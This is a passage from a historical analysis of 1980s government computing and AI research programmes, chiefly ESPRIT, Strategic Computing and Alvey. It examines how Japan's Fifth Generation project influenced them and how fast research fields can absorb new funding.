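The written plan gave critics good reason to worry. DARPA envisioned fully autonomous vehicles that could carry out attack missions as well as reconnaissance. It also stated that defence against nuclear missiles would probably require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems. It responded to fears of war by arguing that the new weapons would deter a massed attack and so make a major conflict less likely. This argument did not address the critics' question of whether the machines would make fatal mistakes.

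Reagan had announced his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, in March 1983, and many critics thought that Strategic Computing was a hidden part of it. Cooper added to this suspicion at a Senate hearing on missile defence. Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked whether a president would have time to decide before an automatic system fired at Soviet missiles. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a "carnival". But Cooper privately doubted that missile defence would work in his lifetime, and he moved as much of that research as he could out of DARPA. The protests did the programme little harm in the Pentagon and may even have helped it there, because officers welcomed the weapons that the critics feared.

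Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett objected on technical grounds. Brooks had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, and Everett had helped to build the country's first computerised air defence system. Both sat on a DARPA-funded Defense Science Board panel that DeLauer had set up to study military uses of the new technology. They doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA believed and questioned some of the applications. Everett thought that the armed forces needed to understand their problems better before buying more computing power. Brooks feared that DARPA would waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that nobody was ready to solve.

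DARPA's plan to rely on engineers from industry partly answered Brooks's concern, because it would leave more researchers free for other work in universities, but it did not answer his doubts about the problems themselves. Brooks proposed concentrating on powerful small computers, which the commercial market was already improving, and the growth of personal computing later made this look like good advice. But the panel did not report until December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the programme. Its chairman, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, endorsed DARPA's applications and suggested others, including logistics and electronic warfare.

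## ESPRIT in the European Community

The European Community approved its own programme, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology (ESPRIT), on 28 February 1984, less than three months after Reagan signed the budget for Strategic Computing. Its planned cost over five years was 1.5 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account), or about £860 million. ESPRIT was more than twice the size of Alvey, but AI was only one part of it. Its planners mainly wanted to make Europe's electronics companies competitive again.

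### The Davignon round table

In the 1960s and 1970s the larger European governments subsidised their own computer companies and bought their products. Guzzetti (1995) argues in *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* that these "national champions" stayed too small to compete with American companies and depended on home markets that were also too small. In 1973 Siemens, Philips and the French company CII tried to develop a joint line of computers. They soon gave up, partly because France preferred an agreement with the American company Honeywell.

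European companies often looked for partners in the United States rather than in Europe. Santangelo (1997), in *The IT Revolution and Europe*, reproduces a count of 214 agreements that twelve leading European firms made between 1980 and 1985. Of these, 71 were with one another and 71 were with American companies. The agreements are counted separately for each firm, so one between two of the twelve probably appears twice. If so, the twelve made fewer agreements with one another than with American companies.

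The Community itself had achieved little. Veronesi (1983), in *Report drawn up on behalf of the Committee on Energy, Research and Technology*, told the European Parliament that in 1974 the Council of national ministers had called for a competitive European computing industry by the early 1980s. The programme the Council approved in 1979 could spend at most 25 million units of account over four years. France and West Germany had attacked the original proposal as a rival to their national programmes, and members of the Parliament complained that the Commission, the Community's executive, had not consulted the industry.

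Étienne Davignon, the Belgian commissioner for industry, therefore started with the companies. *Business Forums and Industrial Policy* (Salén and Ballor, 2026) uses his office's archive to trace his approaches to chief executives back to early 1979. Jacques Maisonrouge, the head of IBM Europe, suggested a round table modelled on the US Business Roundtable. Davignon adopted the idea but left out IBM, which was ten times as big as its nearest competitor in the European computer market. All the other companies opposed IBM's dominance.

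Three of the twelve members were British (GEC, ICL and Plessey), three were West German (AEG, Nixdorf and Siemens) and three were French (Bull, CGE and Thomson). Olivetti and STET were Italian, and Philips was Dutch. Guzzetti quotes a letter in which the twelve told Davignon that European industry had only 10 per cent of the world market in information technology and less than 40 per cent of its own. The companies' sales and profits were too low to pay for the investment they needed, and they warned that most of the industry could disappear unless they carried out a large joint programme.

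The companies faced strong competition from the United States and Japan, although they also had an interest in making their position look desperate because they were asking for public money. According to Hansard (1985), eight out of ten personal computers sold in Europe came from the United States and nine out of ten video recorders from Japan. Commission officials also regarded Japan as a model. In February 1983 one of them wrote a memorandum called "ESPRIT: HOW MITI WOULD DO IT!", which recommended Japanese methods of organising joint research.

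Some of the planning came before MITI presented the Fifth Generation project in October 1981. Davignon had first approached the companies more than two years earlier, and a group of senior executives met in early 1980. The dates of the detailed work are less certain. Salén and Ballor say a joint planning exercise began in early 1981, but Guzzetti dates the first formal meeting of all twelve companies to the end of that year. In October, a Philips executive was still recommending someone to lead the steering committee. The Japanese announcement may have helped win approval for the plan, but it cannot have been the original reason for the plan.

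Engineers from the companies planned the programme in five panels, each covering one area of technology. The companies distrusted one another and doubted that Brussels officials could run such a programme, so they insisted on a special task force outside the Commission's ordinary departments. Robb Wilmot, the managing director of ICL, suspected that about half the members only wanted the money and did not really intend to cooperate. Davignon kept the Commission's competition department out of the planning because it might have opposed a scheme to support a single industry.

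This approach put pressure on the national governments, which had built their own policies around the same companies. As Guzzetti points out, they could not reject the plan without refusing to support those companies.

### From the pilot to the Council decision

The Commission described the research as "pre-competitive", a term British ministers later used for Alvey. According to Guzzetti, the term had no exact definition, but it reassured governments that the Commission would not gain too much power over industry. It also made the projects easier to reconcile with the Community's ban on agreements that restricted competition.

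On 21 December 1982 the Council approved a one-year pilot, with 11.5 million ECU from the Community and the same amount from the participants. The Commission invited proposals in February 1983. The proposals it received had a total cost of 580 million ECU, about 25 times the budget, according to *Technologies de l'information* (1983), an article in the Commission's French magazine, *30 jours d'Europe*. The Commission chose 36 projects at first, and the number later rose to 38.

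The twelve companies had worried about open competition and lobbied for larger shares of the money. They dismissed smaller firms as "poachers" and argued that only large companies could carry out the research and train enough people. Davignon insisted on judging proposals by technical merit. Salén and Ballor report that the twelve still had 21 of their 27 proposals shortlisted, and that these accounted for more than 70 per cent of the budget.

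In June 1983 the Commission proposed a ten-year programme, beginning with a five-year phase. The governments liked the idea but could not agree on how to pay for it. In December the Council agreed how the Commission would manage ESPRIT and postponed the decision on funding, according to Hansard (1983).

Britain and West Germany both thought the cost too high. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *European Policy (European Strategic Research Programme in Information Technology (ESPRIT))* (2014), a list of Thatcher's official papers, records a dispute between Nigel Lawson, the chancellor, and Norman Tebbit, the industry secretary, over how much funding Britain should support and what savings it should make in return. One of Thatcher's officials pointed out that Britain's share of the work would be well above its 22 per cent share of the cost. West Germany proposed limiting spending on all Community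 research to about 600 million ECU a year, and Britain argued for the same limit.

The Council approved ESPRIT on 28 February 1984, after the governments agreed to give it priority within the existing research budget. Kenneth Baker told Parliament the next day that it would have been wrong to approve the programme before the governments were sure they could pay for it (Hansard, 1984). Britain had also won a direct role for national governments in decisions on major projects and wanted people on loan from industry to do much of the management.

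### Areas, rules and the place of AI

The first phase had five areas: advanced microelectronics, software technology, advanced information processing, office systems and computer-integrated manufacturing. Most of the AI was in advanced information processing. *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988*, from the Commission's research information service, CORDIS, describes the area's aim as a move from data processing to knowledge processing, "the key to the next computer generation". MITI had described the Fifth Generation in much the same way. Baker expected the area to produce systems that could reason with the knowledge of experts such as doctors, along with work on speech, images and human thinking.

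The official summary does not divide the budget by area. An equal split among the five areas would have given advanced information processing 150 million ECU of Community money. This is only a rough guide to AI spending, because the area also included signal processing, and the office and manufacturing projects may have used some AI. But four of the five areas had purposes other than AI, and the programme as a whole aimed to supply industry with the technology it would need in the 1990s.

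The Community normally paid half of a project's cost. Each project needed at least two independent companies from different member states, so universities could take part but not run a project by themselves. All the partners in a pilot project jointly owned the results, and companies in other ESPRIT projects had privileged access to those results.

Every year the Commission drafted a work programme setting out the research it would support. It worked with a committee of two representatives from each member state, a group of outside experts, and an executive committee created by the twelve companies. The companies could therefore influence the choice of topics before they applied for funding.

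Tam Dalyell, a Labour member of Parliament, suggested in March 1984 that ESPRIT's budget was "peanuts" compared with the spending of a few Japanese or American firms. According to Hansard, Baker disagreed and pointed to the national programmes that ran alongside ESPRIT. Officials estimated that ESPRIT would equal about 6 per cent of spending on information technology research in the Community, but the Commission's magazine expected it to account for about half of the pre-competitive research.

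### Who received the money

The Commission received 830 proposals in 1984 and 1985 and selected 201, or about one in four. Hansard lists the participants as 263 companies, 104 universities and 81 research institutes. More than half of the companies were small or medium-sized, by Guzzetti's figures, but many of these worked alongside one of the twelve.

Santangelo gives figures for 180 projects, including some from the pilot. Universities and research institutes could take part in all three kinds of project.

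| Year | The twelve, without other companies | The twelve with other companies | Only other companies | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1983 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 25 |
| 1984 | 16 | 36 | 25 | 77 |
| 1985 | 5 | 44 | 29 | 78 |

The twelve took part in roughly two-thirds of the projects throughout, but by 1985 they almost always had other companies as partners. The open calls therefore brought in smaller firms but did little to reduce the involvement of the large ones. GEC took part in 39 projects, Bull in 29 and Thomson in 26. In each of the five countries with a company at the round table, the round-table companies accounted for 45 to 58 per cent of national participation. These figures count places in projects, and a large company could receive much more money from a project than a small partner.

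According to Guzzetti, research bodies took part in 71 per cent of ESPRIT's first-phase projects. Many universities had therefore found industrial partners, but ESPRIT's rules gave them less freedom than Alvey's. Alvey paid all of a university's research costs and funded many projects that involved no company.

### The first review and the wait for more money

The Council had asked for a review after 30 months, or earlier if the Commission had committed 60 per cent of the money. The Commission reached that share so quickly that a three-member review board reported in October 1985, 20 months after the programme was approved. The projects from the first two calls would use up nearly all of the five-year funding.

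The board interviewed 131 organisations and received questionnaires from 238 participants. It found that companies and universities were cooperating well, and that some now wanted to do research together outside ESPRIT. It particularly valued the work on technical standards, but thought there were too many small, loosely connected projects, and that the Commission demanded unnecessary paperwork and took too long to sign contracts and pay. It recommended a second phase, perhaps with more money.

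The review was early and relied heavily on people who had received grants. One of the three board members, A. E. Pannenborg, was the Philips executive who had recommended the head of the steering committee to Davignon in 1981. The board was therefore not fully independent of the people who had planned ESPRIT, though his involvement does not invalidate its findings, especially its criticisms.

A committee of the House of Lords had been more critical in April 1985. It supported ESPRIT but thought the Commission did not monitor projects closely enough. It also argued that research could not reach its full potential while companies still faced different standards and border delays within the Community. In the debate that November, Lord Bruce of Donington asked whether Britain should spend the money on Alvey instead, since researchers could cooperate more easily in one country and one language.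 He weakened his case by crediting the three British companies with about 70 per cent of the European industry, which was the combined share of all twelve companies.

The second phase was urgent because money had been committed so quickly, but the British government opposed the amount the Community planned to spend on collaborative research. About 200 projects and 3,000 researchers spent a year in uncertainty as their first-phase funding ran out, according to The Scientist's *Esprit Funds 2nd Phase of Work*. British groups were especially at risk because their government was also slow to decide what would follow Alvey.

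Veronesi had warned of this danger in 1983. He complained that the Community had suspended other research projects already under way and cut some programmes in their final years, which wasted much of the work. He called reliable funding the first requirement for ESPRIT's success.

The research ministers eventually agreed on a second phase of ESPRIT with 1.6 billion ECU from the Community, about twice its contribution to the first phase. The *Council Decision of 11 April 1988* (Council of the European Communities, 1988) formally approved it.

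### Logic programming in industry and universities

Three of the twelve companies, ICL, Bull and Siemens, had meanwhile set up and paid for their own European Computer-Industry Research Centre (ECRC) in Munich, which worked on many of the same problems as ICOT. ICL's technical journal called it somewhat larger than ICOT, though much less visible. Its researchers helped develop the Knowledge Crunching Machine, an extra processor that ran Prolog 10 to 20 times faster than an ordinary workstation. According to Tech Monitor, a former head of Bull said the good thing about the centre was "that it's ours". The owners kept it separate from European funding programmes.

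ECRC still joined ESPRIT projects. In 1988 it and its three owners proposed the European Declarative System, a parallel computer to manage large stores of information. The project ran from 1989 to 1992. Declarative languages include database query languages as well as Prolog. *The European Declarative System*, by Haworth, Leunig and colleagues, describes plans to support Lisp and ECRC's parallel logic language, Elipsys, along with the Unix operating system and the database language SQL, which many customers already used.

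This was a more cautious plan than ICOT's, whose software ran only on its own machines. It also led to a product. Tech Monitor reported that ICL developed its Goldrush parallel computer from a Community research project in which ECRC was a major partner, almost certainly this one. Goldrush is evidence that ESPRIT research could reach the market, but because the project combined AI with conventional database technology, it provides little evidence about demand for logic programming itself.

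The second phase expanded support for academic researchers. It included basic research in four subjects, including AI and cognitive science, according to CORDIS's *European strategic programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT)*. Universities could now receive up to 100 per cent of the extra, or marginal, costs of a project. The rules still required two independent partners from different member states, but the summary no longer specifies that both had to be companies.

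Europe's logic programmers knew one another before ESPRIT funded any projects. About 150 people from twenty countries attended the first international logic programming conference in Marseille in September 1982, according to the Logic Programming Newsletter (1983). A group of them started COMPULOG under ESPRIT's basic research scheme, combining logic programming with ideas from databases, algebra and AI. They wanted to build on a prototype called Gödel to create a language in which programs, data and knowledge would all take the same logical form.

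In 1991 ESPRIT also began to support a wider network, COMPULOG NET, which started with about 50 member groups. According to CORDIS, Marseille organised the work on constraint logic programming, in which the computer narrows down the possible answers by applying conditions such as "X is less than Y". ECRC led the work on databases, Pisa on the design and meaning of logic languages, London on applications to AI, and Leuven on methods for analysing and transforming programs. The organisers particularly encouraged groups in outlying parts of the Community to join, because membership would give them earlier access to new research.

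The network later grew to more than 100 nodes in over 20 countries, according to COMPULOG NET's *Europe's Network of Excellence in Computational Logic*. Membership is a weak measure of scientific success, but it shows that the field kept growing in Europe after Alvey ended and as the Fifth Generation project was winding down.

### Did the companies become more competitive?

The large companies did begin to work together more. In February 1985 Bull, ICL, Siemens, Nixdorf, Olivetti and Philips agreed to standardise much of their minicomputer software to compete better with IBM. Anders and Hudson (1985), in *Six European Computer Makers Reach Accord Aimed at Competing With IBM*, thought the companies might lose ground anyway. ESPRIT's research had barely started by then, so the agreement probably owed more to the contacts the companies had made while planning the programme. Olivetti, which had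 mostly sought American partners, also developed close links with Bull and Siemens after joining ESPRIT projects.

Improving Europe's market position was much harder. The Commission wanted European companies to win about 30 per cent of the world market within ten years, three times their share at the start. The political scientists Margaret Sharp and John Peterson, whom Salén and Ballor cite, argued that ESPRIT had soon outlived its usefulness. They said it had subsidised "lazy" national champions instead of helping new businesses, and had encouraged Europeans to treat laboratory breakthroughs as a substitute for efficient manufacturing and marketing. Other critics blamed the limited results on the neglect of smaller firms.

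Michel Carpentier, the head of the Commission's task force, said in 1983 that ESPRIT could not close the technology gap alone, but that Europe had little chance of catching up without it. He also wanted governments to open their markets and buy from companies in other member states. The European Commission's *ESPRIT 1991/92* argued that Community research would become more necessary once the single market opened in 1993.

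Carpentier's point is fair, since a programme worth 6 per cent of the Community's research spending in the field could hardly triple the industry's market share. But the Commission itself had set that goal. Its case for continuing ESPRIT was also difficult to disprove, because it could present strong companies as a result of the programme and weak ones as a reason for more support.

The Commission responded to some of the criticism. In the second phase it gave smaller firms a larger share of the budget and moved the programme closer to the market. The share of projects developing prototypes rose from 13 per cent in 1983 to 30 per cent by 1989. An independent board later reviewed the Community's research on information and communications. It accepted that some projects had value, but still recommended that the Community end ESPRIT and two related programmes and replace them with new ones,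 according to CORDIS's *Commission reply to criticism of ESPRIT, RACE and DRIVE*.

In 1994 Davignon and representatives of six of the original twelve companies joined an official group that rejected further subsidies and advised the Community to rely on markets. The governments still renewed ESPRIT for a fourth phase, which ran until 1998 with a budget of about 2 billion ECU.

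## What the three revivals had in common and where they differed

Alvey ended in 1988 and Strategic Computing in 1993, but ESPRIT ran until 1998. The programmes also differed in how much they required of industry, how long approval took and how much they spent on AI.

| | Alvey | Strategic Computing | ESPRIT, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main stated reason | Foreign competition, especially from Japan | Defence against larger forces, and economic strength | Making European electronics companies competitive again |
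| Sponsor | Department of Industry, Ministry of Defence and SERC | DARPA | European Community |
| Total money | £350 million over five years | About $1 billion over ten years | 1.5 billion ECU over five years |
| Industry's contribution | £150 million | None required | About half |
| Estimated AI share | 8–16% of public money | 21–37% of the first three years' budget | Up to 20% |
| Months from October 1981 to approval | 18 | 26 | 28 |
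| Main recipients | Large electronics companies; Imperial and Edinburgh led the universities in AI | Planned: mostly industry, with 25–30% for universities | Twelve large companies, in about two-thirds of projects |
| How funding fell or paused | Successor had about half the annual budget | Deficit-reduction law of 1985 disrupted the budget | A year of uncertainty before a larger second phase |

The AI shares are rough estimates. The lower figure for Alvey leaves out the new computer designs. The figures for Strategic Computing assume that DARPA split the money not meant for military applications equally among chips, computers, AI and shared equipment. The higher figure also includes the money for applications, which relied heavily on AI. The ESPRIT figure assumes that its five areas received equal amounts. Even on generous assumptions, most of the money in all three programmes went to other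 kinds of computing.

Alvey was the more ambitious of the two national programmes relative to its country's size. Its public funding was $360 million over five years, at the exchange rate Stansell used. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years of Strategic Computing, but the United States had roughly four times as many people as Britain.

### How far Japan caused the revivals

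Treleaven made the strongest claim for Japan's influence. He wrote that the European Commission established ESPRIT in response to the Tokyo conference, and that nobody could overstate the Fifth Generation project's effect on how Europe organised research. In *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (1983), Alvey likewise described his committee as the British government's answer to Japan.

Treleaven's account of ESPRIT does not fit the dates, because Davignon began approaching the European companies in 1979. They were already thinking about Japan, but because of its success in selling electronics rather than the Fifth Generation. MITI had brought rival manufacturers together in a chip project in the late 1970s, so Europeans who admired Japanese methods had an example to copy before they heard of the Fifth Generation.

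DARPA's computing budget had been growing for two years by October 1981. According to Roland and Shiman, it was a coincidence that Robert Kahn suggested a large new programme to Robert Cooper just as Japan announced its own. Other American defence advisers were also interested in AI. In the summer of 1981, a Defense Science Board study listed seventeen technologies that could make a tenfold difference to American weapons. It ranked fast military chips first, machine intelligence eighth and supercomputers ninth. George Heilmeier, who had cut DARPA's basic AI research in the 1970s, chaired the study.

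Britain had much less under way. The campaigns for an AI programme and the microchip budget had not yet produced a national plan. In July 1982 a minister still described British support for this kind of computing as "rather fragmentary" (Hansard, 1982). He cited only a £55 million scheme for microelectronics and research council grants. Stansell blames the earlier lack of a programme on battles between government departments and hostility between academic and industrial researchers.

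Japan's announcement therefore had its greatest effect in Britain. Within three months, people from the two campaigns were planning a joint programme costing £250 million. Without it, they might have saved the chip budget and won a modest AI scheme, but they would probably not have asked for so much or got it so soon.

In Washington, the announcement mainly made Congress more willing to pay. Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, was worried about the Fifth Generation, but Cooper, who freely used the Japanese threat as an argument, thought Japan mainly wanted machines that could translate languages.

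The effect of fear of Japan is hardest to detect in ESPRIT. It may have made governments readier to accept the companies' plan, but they still argued over the cost.

Rising American defence spending also helped Strategic Computing. Adjusted for inflation, that spending had fallen by 1977 to its lowest level since 1951, and President Carter had begun to raise it before he left office. He proposed an increase of $26.4 billion for 1982, and Reagan asked for another $32.6 billion. Strategic Computing's first-year budget of $50 million was tiny by comparison, so it was easy to afford. In 1985 Congress passed a deficit-reduction law that ended this growth and also disrupted Strategic Computing's budget. But the build-up cannot explain Alvey or ESPRIT, and it was not enough even in the United States, where Congress refused Cooper's requests for basic research while the defence budget was rising.

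Better and cheaper chips influenced all three programmes, as well as Japan's. They made large AI programs look practical, and they gave governments an industry to protect. These effects explain the spending on computing as a whole better than the spending on AI. In Britain, for instance, the chip makers on the Alvey committee helped reduce AI's share.

Commercial expert systems are a weaker explanation for the revivals. XCON made officials' hopes more believable, but most companies selling these systems appeared too late for customer demand to have persuaded governments to fund the programmes.

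Japan's announcement was thus most useful to people who already had something to propose. It helped them win political support and, in Britain, made their proposals much larger. It did not create the research groups that received the money.

### What put a group in line for the money

Trained people came closest to being essential. Imperial, Edinburgh and Sussex, which had the most Alvey projects in AI, all had established groups. Edinburgh had only four academic staff before it expanded, so the groups did not have to be large. DARPA's plan to choose the recipients directly for its most advanced AI work also favoured established laboratories, and the twelve ESPRIT companies cited their capacity when arguing for more of the money.

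Understaffed groups could still win money but had trouble using it, as happened with the Orion project at Cambridge. Many British companies had little AI expertise and took part by partnering with a university that had it.

Working tools also helped, though less reliably. Edinburgh's programming languages and Sussex's POPLOG system made both universities useful to other researchers. In the United States, the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California ran a service that got researchers' chip designs manufactured. Kahn had supported the service since 1979, and Strategic Computing included more money for such shared equipment. The Munich centre owned by ICL, Bull and Siemens had its own parallel language to offer ESPRIT's logic programmers.

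But a good tool was not enough to bring in large sums. Sussex took part in more AI projects than Manchester but received less than half as much funding for them. Manchester was a partner in Flagship, a project to build a new computer. A group could therefore be well funded without a finished tool if the funder wanted to pay for building one.

The evidence is mixed on whether an early written plan brought a field more money. IKBS had a strategy a year before the man-machine interface did, and spending on it rose to almost twice what the Alvey committee had proposed. But the man-machine interface also received slightly more than the committee had proposed, even without an early plan. And so much of the IKBS money went on computer designs that AI programs gained much less than the total suggests.

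Who wrote the plan mattered more in Strategic Computing and ESPRIT than in Alvey. For Strategic Computing, DARPA used estimates from researchers it had funded for years. The twelve companies that planned ESPRIT went on to dominate the shortlist for its pilot, while smaller firms had no part in the planning and depended on the open calls for proposals.

Allies inside the funding agency were a great advantage, and the best American laboratories worked hard to keep them. After a meeting of DARPA-funded researchers in Monterey in April 1980, Michael Dertouzos of MIT wrote his colleagues a sixteen-page report on the agency's organisation, budgets, contracts and current interests. He attached a seating plan of the dinner that marked everyone who had studied, taught or worked at MIT. When Cooper was due to visit in October 1982, Dertouzos told his staff which laboratories had impressed Cooper most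 and least, so that MIT could learn from both. Roland and Shiman describe how Kahn's office helped the laboratories in turn, sometimes rewriting their budget requests in terms that Congress wanted to hear.

In Britain, Kowalski had a seat on a research council subcommittee and still had to fight for logic programming. Michie had less influence than before the Lighthill report, and Alvey largely left out his subject, machine learning. His case suggests that good people and methods could miss out on funding if nobody in charge wanted them, although officials may have had other reasons for leaving machine learning out.

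How much a university needed industrial partners depended on each programme's rules. ESPRIT's first phase required them, but nearly half of Alvey's IKBS projects involved only universities. Strategic Computing paid universities and companies under contract and did not require a laboratory to have a partner.

All three programmes put AI under another heading. Britain used "intelligent knowledge-based systems" and the Community "advanced information processing". DARPA first called its AI topics "generic applications", then called that layer of the programme "intelligent functional capabilities" in the published plan. Roland and Shiman think Kahn chose the word "applications" to satisfy Cooper, who wanted practical results, while continuing to plan the research he had always wanted. The British problem was different, since American officials spoke openly about AI. An acceptable name could help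 a group if the old name had a bad reputation, but no case shows a group winning money because of its name alone.

These comparisons rely on records that over-represent the survivors. Jim Howe wrote the history of the Edinburgh department he had led, and Kowalski described his own career. Unusually, Michie wrote at length about a laboratory that lost its support. Keliher ranked the leading recipients, but the groups behind the 80 rejected IKBS applications are mostly unknown. The American evidence has a similar weakness. Roland and Shiman got more and better documents from the garages, attics and basements of former DARPA employees than from DARPA itself. Such collections are more likely to cover researchers the agency supported than those it turned down.

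A fair test would list all the AI groups working in, say, 1975 and record their staff, tools and contacts before anyone knew which would survive. Without such a test, we cannot rule out that several groups had everything Edinburgh had and still disappeared.

### Why money can arrive before the researchers

A legislature can triple a research budget in one vote, but training a new PhD researcher takes several years. This matters because a field's absorptive capacity, the rate at which it can turn added money into good research, depends on its people, tools and plans.

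Equipment can be slow to arrive too. When Cooper ran NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, his engineers asked to build a computer with many processors for handling images from spacecraft. He agreed within a week, in January 1977, and promised them five times their budget. It took a year to issue the request for proposals and almost two more to sign the contract to build the machine. NASA received it in May 1983, four years after Cooper had left.

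The shortage of people was worse. Eric Roberts, who headed the computer science department at Wellesley College in the early 1980s, describes it in Stanford University's *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?*. American and Canadian universities awarded only 248 doctorates in computer science in 1979. Fewer than 100 of the new graduates chose academic careers, although more than 650 academic posts were open. Between 1975 and 1979, the number of American computer science teachers with doctorates rose by 4 per cent, from 805 to 837. Student demand was growing by 15 to 20 per cent a year, which amounts to at least 75 per cent over the same four years.

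Comparing jobs with new graduates exaggerates the number of posts that stayed empty, because departments could also recruit from other universities and other subjects. In 1979–80, according to Peter Denning's *Eating Our Seed Corn* (1981), the average department had 3.6 posts open and filled 2.5 of them. But half of the open posts were to replace people who had left, so the average department gained less than one person. Any professor it hired from another university left a vacancy there.

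The shortage tended to perpetuate itself. *Computer Manpower*, which Kent Curtis wrote at the National Science Foundation in 1982, explained that industry was coping better than universities because a company could retrain a physicist or an economist, whereas a university normally wanted a doctorate in the subject. In a survey by the foundation, 80 per cent of universities had responded to the extra students by increasing teaching loads, and 35 per cent said their staff had fewer opportunities for research. Graduate students could see this overwork, which made academic jobs less attractive to them. Curtis could not see how supply would catch up with demand in less than a generation.

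The number of new computer science doctorates grew, but much of the increase came after Strategic Computing's first contracts. The foundation's figures, as reported by the National Academies, show 218 doctorates in 1980, 295 in 1984 and 612 in 1989, though sources disagree on the numbers because they define the subject differently. On these figures, annual output rose by only about a third in the four years to 1984, then more than doubled in the next five. Meanwhile, universities had begun to turn undergraduates away. In the mid-1980s Berkeley admitted only students with perfect grades to its main computing degree. Roberts attributes the long fall in bachelor's degrees that followed to a lack of teachers rather than a lack of interest.

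Strategic Computing and Alvey both faced a shortage of staff. DARPA's plan called for 1,500 to 2,000 professionals in its new research groups, as many people as earned computer science doctorates in the United States and Canada in six to eight years at the 1979 rate. Not every member of a group needed a doctorate, and many would come from industry. But most of those people already had jobs, and hiring them would leave gaps elsewhere.

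### How the size of a field limits its growth

The United States planned a steep increase in spending. Kahn's office had $82 million in 1982, and Strategic Computing was to spend $150 million in its third year. If the office's ordinary budget had stayed at $82 million, the combined total would have been almost three times that amount, although the office did not manage all of the new money.

A calculation with assumed numbers shows what such an increase can do. Suppose one field has 50 supervisors and another has 10. Each supervisor can run one project and trains one new researcher every two years. New researchers can run projects as soon as they finish training, but they do not yet train anyone. Nobody leaves, and each field starts with exactly enough money for its projects.

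| | Field of 50 | Field of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| New researchers per year | 25 | 5 |
| People able to run projects after four years | 150 | 30 |
| Years needed to use three times its own budget | 4 | 4 |
| Years needed to use a budget for 150 projects | 4 | 28 |

If the funder triples each field's budget, both fields need four years to catch up, and until then they have too few suitable people to spend all the money. In the first year of a five-year programme, the larger field can run 50 of the 150 projects that the budget allows, then 75, 100, 125 and finally 150. Over the five years, it can use two-thirds of its money well, as can the smaller field.

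If the two fields receive the same sum, they differ greatly in how much of it they can use well. A field with 10 supervisors and money for 150 projects could use only 13 per cent of the money well in five years. This could happen if a funding cut had reduced the field from 50 supervisors to 10 and the government then based its new budget on the size of a foreign programme. In the early 1980s, governments did not base their budgets on the number of supervisors.

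The result depends on when new researchers start training others. If they start at once, each field grows by half every year. The larger field reaches 150 people in a little under three years and the smaller one in a little under seven. The gap is narrower but still wide. Real fields would fall between the two versions because new researchers usually need some experience before they supervise.

Returning researchers could also help a field grow much faster. If 20 trained people had left the smaller field for other work and returned when funding resumed, it would have 30 people immediately instead of after four years. Kahn similarly argued that the laboratories had people and ideas to spare. To the extent that he was right, they could expand without waiting for new graduates. Speech research, which DARPA had cut in the 1970s, was among the first four areas of AI in its 1983 plan.

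How quickly officials commit money does not show that a field can absorb it. The Alvey directorate committed most of its money in 21 months. In that time, the larger field in the first version of the example would have grown to only about 94 people for 150 projects. The number of applications is also a poor guide, because a company can apply before it has hired anyone to do the work.

### Higher pay instead of more research

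When research funding grows faster than the number of researchers, employers compete for the researchers already available. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the supply of researchers does not grow much when pay rises. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American survey data and found that government spending on research and development significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that estimates that ignore this effect may overstate the benefits of research policy by 30 to 50 per cent.

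The pattern across fields supports him. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about the study, points out that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers had little to do with defence and did not get the same pay rises. If engineers' pay had risen in general, they should have benefited too.

If a funder increases a budget by 30 per cent, all of it goes on salaries, and competition for staff raises pay by 10 per cent, the money buys only about 18 per cent more research time. Private companies may also do less research if government spending makes electrical engineers more expensive, because a computer manufacturer with no government contract has to pay more for the same staff.

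Later work was more encouraging. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied French companies and industries in several rich countries. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports that they found a 10 per cent increase in public money for defence research led to 4.3 per cent more private research spending. Their abstract, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, adds that the extra private spending reflected more research jobs and not just higher labour costs.

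Both results can be right. Moretti and his colleagues measured effects across whole industries, which can hire from a large pool of engineers and have time to adjust. Goolsbee's warning is more relevant to a small field in its first few years of growth, such as AI in 1983, though neither study measured the pay of AI researchers. Higher pay may also persuade more students to enter the field, but they would need years to train, so a short study can miss this benefit.

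### When the growth stops

A field that expands quickly can later face a different shortage, with plenty of trained people but not enough money. This happened at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, after 1998. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) recount in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the NIH's supporters in Congress had wanted to double its budget over ten years. The Clinton administration chose to do it in five.

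*Be Careful What You Wish For*, the two economists' shorter article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that the budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. This was an increase of 66 per cent after adjusting for the rising cost of medical research. The government then kept the budget almost level, and by 2007 it was worth 10.9 per cent less than at its 2004 peak, after the same adjustment.

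The number of American biomedical papers kept growing during the boom, but not noticeably faster than before. That is weak evidence of waste, because research can take years to publish and a count of papers does not measure their quality. Freeman and Van Reenen accepted that they could not show how much a slower increase would have achieved.

The harm to researchers is clearer. During the boom, laboratories hired many more postdoctoral researchers, who have doctorates but usually work for a senior scientist. When the growth stopped, these people were looking for independent posts and grants of their own. NIH cut the number of new awards by 20 per cent between 2003 and 2006, while applications kept rising. Scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied several times, and by 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for every award. This is another reason not to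 treat a large number of applications as a sign of a healthy field.

Young scientists were already at a disadvantage. The average age at which a researcher won a first major NIH grant rose from 35 in 1970 to almost 43 in 2005. People aged 35 or under received 22 per cent of the grants in 1980 and only 3 per cent in 2005. The trend began before the boom, which did not reverse it even though NIH had nearly twice as much money to give out.

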